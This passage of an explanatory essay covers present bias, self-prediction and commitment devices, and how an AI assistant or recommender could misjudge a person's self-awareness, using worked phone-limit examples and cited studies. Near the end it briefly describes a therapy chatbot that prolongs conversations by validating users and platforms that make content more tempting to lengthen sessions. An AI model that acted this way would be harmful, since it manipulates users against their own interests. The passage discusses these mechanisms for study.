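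People may mispredict their behavior for reasons other than present bias. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, study one possible reason, which is that people are too optimistic about how much free time they will have. Participants divided tasks between later the same day and two days ahead, and could change the split that evening. A week later, some saw a summary of how much work they had put off and how well they had predicted their bedtimes. Among people who had put work off in the first week, those who saw the summary put off less in the second.

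Breig and colleagues argue that present bias alone can't explain this improvement, because learning about the bias doesn't remove it. But someone who had been too optimistic could use the summary to plan more realistically. They classify 39 per cent of the people they analysed as optimistic, 25 per cent as present-biased and 21 per cent as both. These labels are rough, because they come from comparing each person with a similar one who saw no summary.

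### Accurate predictions for the wrong reasons

People can also learn to predict their behaviour without understanding it. In *Misinterpreting Yourself*, Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2024) model people who persistently underestimate their present bias and find other explanations for their lapses. They remember what they did but not exactly why, so they infer their reasons from their actions. For example, a smoker who smokes more than planned might decide that smoking helps them concentrate.

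Suppose a student has a β of ½ but believes they have no present bias. The enjoyment of one more party is 6 minus the number they have already been to that month, and each party has a later cost of 2. The number of parties need not be whole. The best number is 4, because the enjoyment of another party has fallen to 2 by then. A sophisticated student would go to 5, because the later cost feels like only 1.

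The naive student also goes to 5 parties, but expected to go to 4. They are sure they gave the later cost its full weight, so they conclude that parties are more enjoyable than they thought. Suppose the student judges parties each month by averaging how enjoyable parties seem at the time, which is correct on average, with their general belief about parties. The higher belief makes them go to more parties, which raises the belief further.

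The process settles when they believe that the enjoyment starts at 8 instead of 6. They then act as though it starts at 7, halfway between the two, and go to 6 parties, because 7 − 6 is 1. They also predict 6 parties, because 8 − 6 is 2. Their prediction is now exactly right, but they still think they have no present bias, and they go to more parties than the sophisticated student. Heidhues and colleagues call this apparent sophistication.

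The mistake shows when circumstances change. If the later cost of each party rises to 4, the student expects to cut back to 4 parties, because 8 − 4 equals the new cost. At first they cut back only to 5, because the new cost feels like 2, which equals 7 − 5.

Heidhues and colleagues argue that apparent sophistication fits the behaviour of experienced payday-loan borrowers better than true sophistication does. These borrowers, whom Allcott and colleagues studied, misjudged how they would respond to a change in incentives. But Heidhues and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had explicitly tested for apparent sophistication. In *Forward and Backward Naivete in Unpleasant Tasks*, McGranaghan, O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2026) plan a related test of whether people recognise the effects of present bias on their past choices. The study is due to run until June 2027.

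### Offering a commitment

In the bed-net study, buying a commitment contract was a poor sign of sophistication. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The condition offers no financial advantage, so someone without present bias has no reason to accept it, but 49 per cent did. The share was 64 per cent for a target of 8 visits and 32 per cent for a target of 16.

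The researchers also offered members contracts that paid $80 only if they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, which makes no sense as self-control. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people misjudge what such contracts are worth, or like to say yes. Even a low rate of random mistakes can greatly inflate take-up. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time, 14 per cent will accept it.

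Making members more aware of their present bias led them to accept fewer contracts to visit more often. Before choosing, some members saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This raised the estimated share of their present bias that they foresaw from 30 per cent to 49 per cent.

An example shows why someone who expects more present bias might want a contract less. Suppose a gym visit has a later benefit worth $8. The effort is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $10, and the person learns the cost only on the day. A contract charges them $1 if they don't go.

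| β̂ | Expected chance of going without the contract | Expected chance of going with it | Expected effect of the contract on their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | −$0.15 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 72% | −$0.18 |
| 0.6 | 48% | 54% | −$0.29 |

The more present bias people expect, the more often they expect to pay the penalty. A larger penalty could still appeal to the last person. With a $9 penalty, they would expect to go every time, which would be worth $3 on average, compared with $2.69 without a contract. The person with a β̂ of 0.8 already expects $3.07 without a contract, so no penalty would appeal to them. Refusing a contract therefore doesn't show that someone is naive.

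Carrera and colleagues found that how much members would pay for an attendance bonus was a better measure. Someone who expects to go 8 times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If they would pay more, they probably want the bonus to change their behaviour. On average, members would pay $1.78 for each extra visit a bonus led them to make, and the information about past attendance increased this amount. Random errors tend to cancel out over many people, but a third of the individual estimates were negative, so the measure is unreliable for any one person.

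### What a reward learner could take from each test

Accepting a commitment, such as a gym contract or a limit on phone use, should barely change a learner's estimate of one person's self-awareness. Carrera and colleagues found little connection between acceptance and either actual or perceived present bias. A learner that treated acceptance as proof of sophistication could overestimate how much the person dislikes exercise, as in the earlier gym example, and might also recommend more contracts. The 12-visit contract increased attendance by an average of 3.5 visits, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that it left the people who chose it an average of $18.69 worse off, judged by their long-run preferences.

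A prediction is more useful because it gives the learner a number to compare with behaviour. If the person does less than they predicted, the learner can estimate β̂, but it should first check whether they were busier than expected. Otherwise, it could attribute a delay that was sensible on the day to present bias and underestimate how burdensome the work was. It might suggest a penalty when a reminder of how long similar work had taken would be more helpful.

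If the prediction is accurate, the learner should ask for another one when circumstances change. In the party example, if the learner knows β and the later cost, and concludes from the student's accurate prediction that they are sophisticated, it will infer that the enjoyment starts at 7 instead of 6 and recommend 5 parties instead of 4. If it doesn't know β and assumes no present bias, it will infer a starting value of 8 and recommend 6 parties, which is what the student already does. A wrong prediction after the cost rises would show that one of the learner's assumptions was wrong.

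Only the extra chance tests self-awareness through behaviour alone, but many people will show no reversal, and the learner shouldn't treat that as evidence for either type. The learner can interpret a reversal better if it also asks for a prediction. The unbiased person with uncertain costs would predict a 50 per cent chance of finishing in week 2, and over many such tasks would finish then about half the time. The naive person would be sure of finishing in week 2 but never would. The learner would still need to ask what cost the person expected that week, because someone who was too optimistic about their free time could make the same confident mistake.

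## A phone assistant that acts on the wrong estimate

Once a learner starts giving advice, its mistakes affect both the person and the evidence it receives next. Suppose using an app gives someone a reward of 6 in the evening and a reward of −11 the next day from lost sleep, so each evening of use leaves them 5 worse off. As in the earlier examples, β is ½ and δ is 1. The night before, they can set a limit that blocks the app for the following evening, and the effort of setting it has a reward of −0.5.

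If nothing blocks the app, both types use it, because the later cost feels like 5.5 and the app is worth 6. The sophisticated person foresees this the night before, when the harm of 5 feels like 2.5, so they set the limit. The naive person agrees that using the app would be a mistake but expects not to use it, so they see no reason to set one.

### What the assistant infers

Suppose an assistant knows everything except the later cost, and sees the naive person use the app without a limit. If it assumes the person is sophisticated, it infers that they knew they would use the app and didn't think preventing this was worth an effort of 0.5. It concludes that half the harm is at most 0.5, so the harm is at most 1 and the later cost at most 7, when the harm is really 5.

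The assistant could also lock the whole phone every evening. The person would lose 2 from missed calls but end up 3 better off overall. The assistant rejects this option because, by its estimate, the person would end up at least 1 worse off.

An assistant that correctly assumed naivety would learn less from the same evening. The lack of a limit would give it no information, and the person's use of the app would show only that the later harm was at most 12. It wouldn't know whether the app did any harm, so it would have a reason to ask the person how they felt the next day.

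Now suppose the assistant is given the later cost of 11, detects that the sophisticated person has set a limit and assumes they are naive. A naive person would expect to leave the app alone anyway, so the assistant can't explain the limit as a precaution. It could infer that the person enjoys an evening more when the app is blocked. Since that extra enjoyment is a day away and counts for half, it must be worth at least 1 to justify the effort of setting the limit.

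The assistant could instead attribute the limit to noise. If α is 1 and only the decision about the limit is noisy, a naive person sets a limit on 38 per cent of nights and a sophisticated person on 88 per cent. Noise could therefore easily explain why a naive person set a limit once, but not why they set one regularly.

On most evenings the invented taste does no harm, because the assistant blocks an app that the person wants blocked. But suppose a friend's concert is on the app one evening, and watching it gives the person a benefit of 6 and a loss of only 5.5 the next day. They would be 0.5 better off watching. The assistant estimates that they gain at least 1 from the block, so it hides the concert.

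### Why more evenings don't correct the mistake

Suppose the assistant that assumes sophistication starts by treating 7 and 11 as equally likely later costs. With α = 1, a sophisticated person would leave the limit off on 50 per cent of nights if the cost were 7, and on 12 per cent if it were 11. After one night without a limit, the assistant assigns a probability of 19 per cent to 11, the true value. After three such nights in a row, that probability falls to 1 per cent. The naive person sometimes sets a limit by chance, which is evidence for 11, but on average each night still roughly halves the odds of the true value.

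If the assistant could infer any value for the later cost, it would eventually settle on 6, which would mean that the app does no harm. A sophisticated person whom the app did not harm would set a limit on 38 per cent of nights, exactly as often as the naive person does.

The record of evening use might not reveal the mistake if the assistant also had to infer the app's immediate reward. Suppose the evening choice is noisy too, and people plan as though it won't be. The naive person then uses the app on 62 per cent of the evenings when it is available, whereas a later cost of 6 predicts 95 per cent. But the assistant could match both observed rates by setting the reward and the later cost at 1 each, and it would still conclude that the app was harmless.

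The assistant that assumes naivety could discover its mistake on a dull evening when the app gave only 5. The sophisticated person could resist the app and wouldn't bother with a limit, while someone who enjoyed having it blocked would still set one. But once the assistant blocks the app automatically, the person no longer has to decide, so the assistant never gets this evidence. Similarly, an assistant that never locks the naive person's phone never learns how much better they feel after an evening without the app.

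### How different kinds of help turn out

The table shows what happens when the assistant offers each of four kinds of help. The deadlines come from the earlier example of the report and the cinema, and the other rows come from the phone example. We assume that an assistant that has identified the person's type correctly has also learned the later cost, perhaps by asking.

| Help | Naive, treated as naive | Naive, treated as sophisticated | Sophisticated, treated as naive | Sophisticated, treated as sophisticated |
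|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of past use, the night before | Helps if β̂ falls below 0.545, because the person then sets a limit | Assistant sees no need for it, and the person keeps losing 5 | Person already knows, so it is only a nuisance | Assistant sees no need for it, correctly |
| Added option to override a limit instantly | Assistant leaves it out, because the person would use it | No effect, because the person sets no limit | Person foresees using it, stops setting limits and loses 5 | Assistant leaves it out, and the limit keeps working |
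| Deadline for the report | Week 2, and the person loses 5 | Week 3, and the person loses 8 | Week 2, and the person loses 5 | Week 3, and the person loses 3 |
| Offer of a limit costing 0.5 | Person declines, so the assistant must find another remedy | Person declines, and the assistant infers that the app does little harm | Assistant sees no use for it, so a person with no other limit loses 5 | Person accepts and is 4.5 better off |

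The threshold for reminders is a β̂ of 6/11. A person whose β̂ is higher expects the later cost of 11 to outweigh the app's immediate reward of 6, and so expects to resist. A reminder that lowered β̂ from 1 to 0.6 would make them much more self-aware without changing what they did, because 0.6 is still above the threshold.

The override causes the most surprising harm. Once the assistant has inferred a taste for evenings without the app, it predicts that the person will leave the limit in place, because using the app is worth only 0.5 in the moment and the supposed taste is worth at least 1. The override therefore seems harmless and useful in emergencies. But the sophisticated person knows that they would use it on the first evening, so the limit no longer protects them.

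An added option can also help a naive person and drive a sophisticated one away. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026) study how someone in charge can steer a present-biased person by adding or removing steps in a project. In their example, an engineer called Bob has a β of ½, so the 36 he will get for finishing feels like 18. His manager wants him to do an evaluation that he would otherwise skip.

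The manager first removes the shortcut Bob would have taken. Bob then sets off on another route that skips the evaluation, because it feels like a cost of exactly 18. After his first step, he finds a link she has added, which leads to the evaluation at a cost of 1. From there, finishing with the evaluation feels like a cost of 11 and finishing without it feels like 12, so he changes his plan and does it.

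This works because Bob is naive. Belova and colleagues don't consider a sophisticated Bob, but we can work out what he would do from their numbers. He would foresee the switch, so the route would feel like 20.5 from the start. The other routes feel like 20. Every route would then feel like more than 18, so he would never begin. Without the added link, he would have finished the project by the route that skips the evaluation.

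### Limits on two thousand phones

Researchers can measure how well people predict their own phone use. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, this use averaged 153 minutes a day.

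A randomly chosen 60 per cent of participants could set daily limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When they reached a limit, some participants could get more time immediately, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others could get none. The researchers guided people through setting limits that matched the use they said they wanted, but didn't pay them to set any.

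Among these participants, 89 per cent set a limit that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had one in the last three weeks of the study. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. If people had kept to their limits, it would have fallen by about 53 minutes. Allcott and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to people giving themselves extra time. On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

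Before the experiment, only 5 per cent of the people surveyed used an app to limit their phone use. An assistant that assumed sophistication would have inferred that the other 95 per cent had little to gain from one. The high take-up suggests that inference would have been wrong for many, but not necessarily because they were naive. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may not have known about existing tools, or may have found them too easy to evade. The experiment may also have attracted people unusually keen on limits, or the time people lose to temptation may not be very valuable to them.

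Acceptance alone could also be misleading, as it was with the gym members who accepted contradictory contracts. Allcott and colleagues think this is less of a problem here, because participants kept their limits for weeks and those who set tighter limits were more likely to say they wanted to use their phones less.

To measure naivety, the researchers asked people to predict their use over the next three weeks. They first told each participant their recent average and offered either $1 or $5 for a prediction within 15 minutes a day of their actual use. People who had neither limits nor payments for cutting down still underestimated their use by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent.

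In the study's model, temptation adds γ to the value of each hour of use in the moment, and people expect it to add γ̃. Naive people expect no temptation (γ̃ = 0), and sophisticated people predict it correctly (γ̃ = γ). Limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. If the limits removed all temptation, then temptation had directly caused that much use a day. People failed to foresee 6.1 minutes of it, so on this assumption they underestimated temptation by about 25 per cent.

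That percentage depends on how well the limits worked. If they removed only half the temptation, people would have underestimated it by about an eighth. In either case, the average participant was closer to sophisticated than naive. But an assistant could still go wrong by treating them as sophisticated. In the worked example, someone who foresaw three-quarters of their present bias would have a β̂ of 0.625, still expect to resist the app and set no limit. The time people spend on real phones can vary by minutes, so partial awareness probably has more gradual effects.

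Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day. About half of this comes from habit, because heavy use now makes heavy use later more attractive. They measured habit by paying a quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day, and in the fourth to sixth weeks after the payments ended they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than others. If an assistant wrongly rejects a remedy, the delay could therefore make the problem worse.

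The 31 per cent is less certain than the measured 16 per cent because it depends on the model. The model predicts that limits will reduce use more and more as old habits fade, but their effect shrank slightly over the study. The model also estimates that temptation costs the average person only about 22 cents a day, so most people would gain from a remedy only if it cost very little. People varied widely, though, and 13 per cent of participants lost more than 100 minutes a day to self-control problems.

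### Recommenders that learn from what people watch

Models of recommendation rarely estimate how self-aware people are. In the scrolling model described earlier, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the user's deliberate side has full foresight. The platform's goal is to make people happy, but it measures only how long they stay.

Each item is worth v to the deliberate side while it still wants more, and uses up time worth W. After each item, the deliberate side still wants more with probability q. With probability p, an item hooks the impulsive side, and the person goes on to the next one regardless. The expected number of items in a session is

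1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the expected benefit to the person is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is ½. The table shows what happens if the person opens the app and the platform makes its content more tempting without making it better.

| Chance that an item hooks the person (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
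| 0.9 | 11 | −5 |

A platform that took longer sessions as a sign of happiness would keep raising p. It would get no warning until p passed 0.8 and people stopped opening the app.

If the deliberate side were naive and expected to leave as soon as it had seen enough, even that warning would disappear. The person would expect a benefit of 4 from every visit and keep coming back when p is 0.9, losing 5 each time. A platform that assumed the person had foresight would conclude from the repeated visits that they were worthwhile, just as the phone assistant does when it sees no limit.

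This also affects how a platform could check its assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest looking at how often people visit and whether more of them choose to add breaks to their feeds. Naive people might neither visit less nor add breaks, however badly their sessions turned out. The paper also suggests asking people after a session whether it was time well spent, which depends much less on foresight.

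In Anwar and colleagues' model, which leaves out self-awareness, each item's score is a weighted average of its lasting value and its temptation. For someone who gives lasting value a weight of a quarter and temptation three quarters, a documentary with a lasting value of 8 and a temptation of 2 scores 3.5. They watch it if their alternatives off the platform score less. If the platform also recommends a gossip clip with a lasting value of 1 and a temptation of 6, the clip scores 4.75, so they watch that instead and get a lasting value of 1 rather than 8.

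Their recommender therefore accounts for what the person would otherwise do. It might suggest a popular science programme to someone who would otherwise gamble, and something much less tempting to a student who ought to be revising.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that protecting people from temptation makes it harder to learn what they like. A platform learns by showing people varied items, but a larger selection is more likely to include something that tempts them away from a better choice. Their model also doesn't account for people who stay away on purpose. If a sophisticated user deleted the app before an exam, the recommender could record only that they had chosen something else, and might overestimate how appealing their alternatives were.

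Shirali's model, in which people steer an algorithm by turning down its recommendations, also covers chatbots, such as a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating whatever the person feels. The model assumes that the person's rational side knows how long the impulsive side will stay once a conversation starts. Someone who wrongly expected to leave after a minute would have much less reason to refuse the conversation, and the chatbot's developer could mistake the long session for a useful one.

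*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) tests whether language models, rather than their users, favour the present or the future. A model that favoured the future could still give bad advice if it misjudged how well a user foresaw their own lapses.

### What a designer could do

One response is for the phone assistant to allow for both types. Suppose it starts by treating the two types as equally likely, and the two later costs, 7 and 11, as equally likely for each type. After three nights without a limit, it gives the true cost of 11 a probability of 40 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the assistant that assumed sophistication. At 40 per cent, the expected harm is 2.6 an evening, so locking the phone at a cost of 2 is worthwhile.

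The result depends on the assistant's initial beliefs. If it had given a later cost of 11 a probability of only 20 per cent, the expected harm after the same three nights would be 1.6 and it would reject the lock. Observing more nights wouldn't resolve this, because a naive person's failure to set a limit gives no information about which of the two costs is right. If the assistant also allows that the person may like evenings without the app, it may be unable to distinguish that taste from self-awareness, as with the walker who took a detour around the donut shop.

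The assistant could get some of the missing information by asking the person. As in the earlier tests, comparing their prediction with what they did the next evening would help to show their type. Asking again the following morning could reveal the later harm, which neither the limit nor the use shows directly. Real answers would be less clear, since the average error in the phone experiment was only about six minutes a day. An assistant would need many predictions from one person to distinguish naivety from an unusual week.

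An assistant could also ask for general instructions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares an AI agent that receives 13 of a person's past choices between lotteries with one that receives the person's written instructions. Unlike people choosing between lotteries, a phone user has to predict their own lapses. A naive person might write that they want to sleep well and don't need the app blocked. The assistant should take the goal of sleeping well seriously, but check the prediction that no block is needed against what the person does.

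A designer can also look for help that works for either type. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), suggests that governments could require phones and platforms either to prompt people to set limits or to apply default limits that people can change. In the worked example, a default limit would save the naive person 5 an evening without requiring them to foresee the problem. It would also save the sophisticated person the effort of setting one.

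Choosing how strict to make the limit is difficult. *SwitchTube* (2026), which presents a prototype tool for managing screen time, notes that stricter tools generally reduce use more. But Allcott and colleagues warn that people may abandon a limit they can't relax. The built-in tools on most phones let people override a limit immediately, and that option made the limit useless to the sophisticated person.

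They suggest a short delay as a compromise, because temptation may fade within minutes. Suppose the person has to ask for the app far enough ahead that neither its reward nor its cost feels immediate. On an ordinary evening, using it would then seem to be worth −2.5, so neither type would ask and the app would stay blocked. On the evening of the friend's concert, it would seem to be worth 0.25, so both types would ask for the app and get it, provided that asking took almost no effort. If the wait were so short that the app's reward still felt immediate, both types would ask for it every evening.

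Delayed requests would also give the assistant better evidence than app use does, because they show what the person wants when they aren't tempted. But a naive person who expects to leave the app alone has little reason not to request it just in case, so requests would need to take a little effort. The assistant should still ask the next morning whether the evening was worth it.
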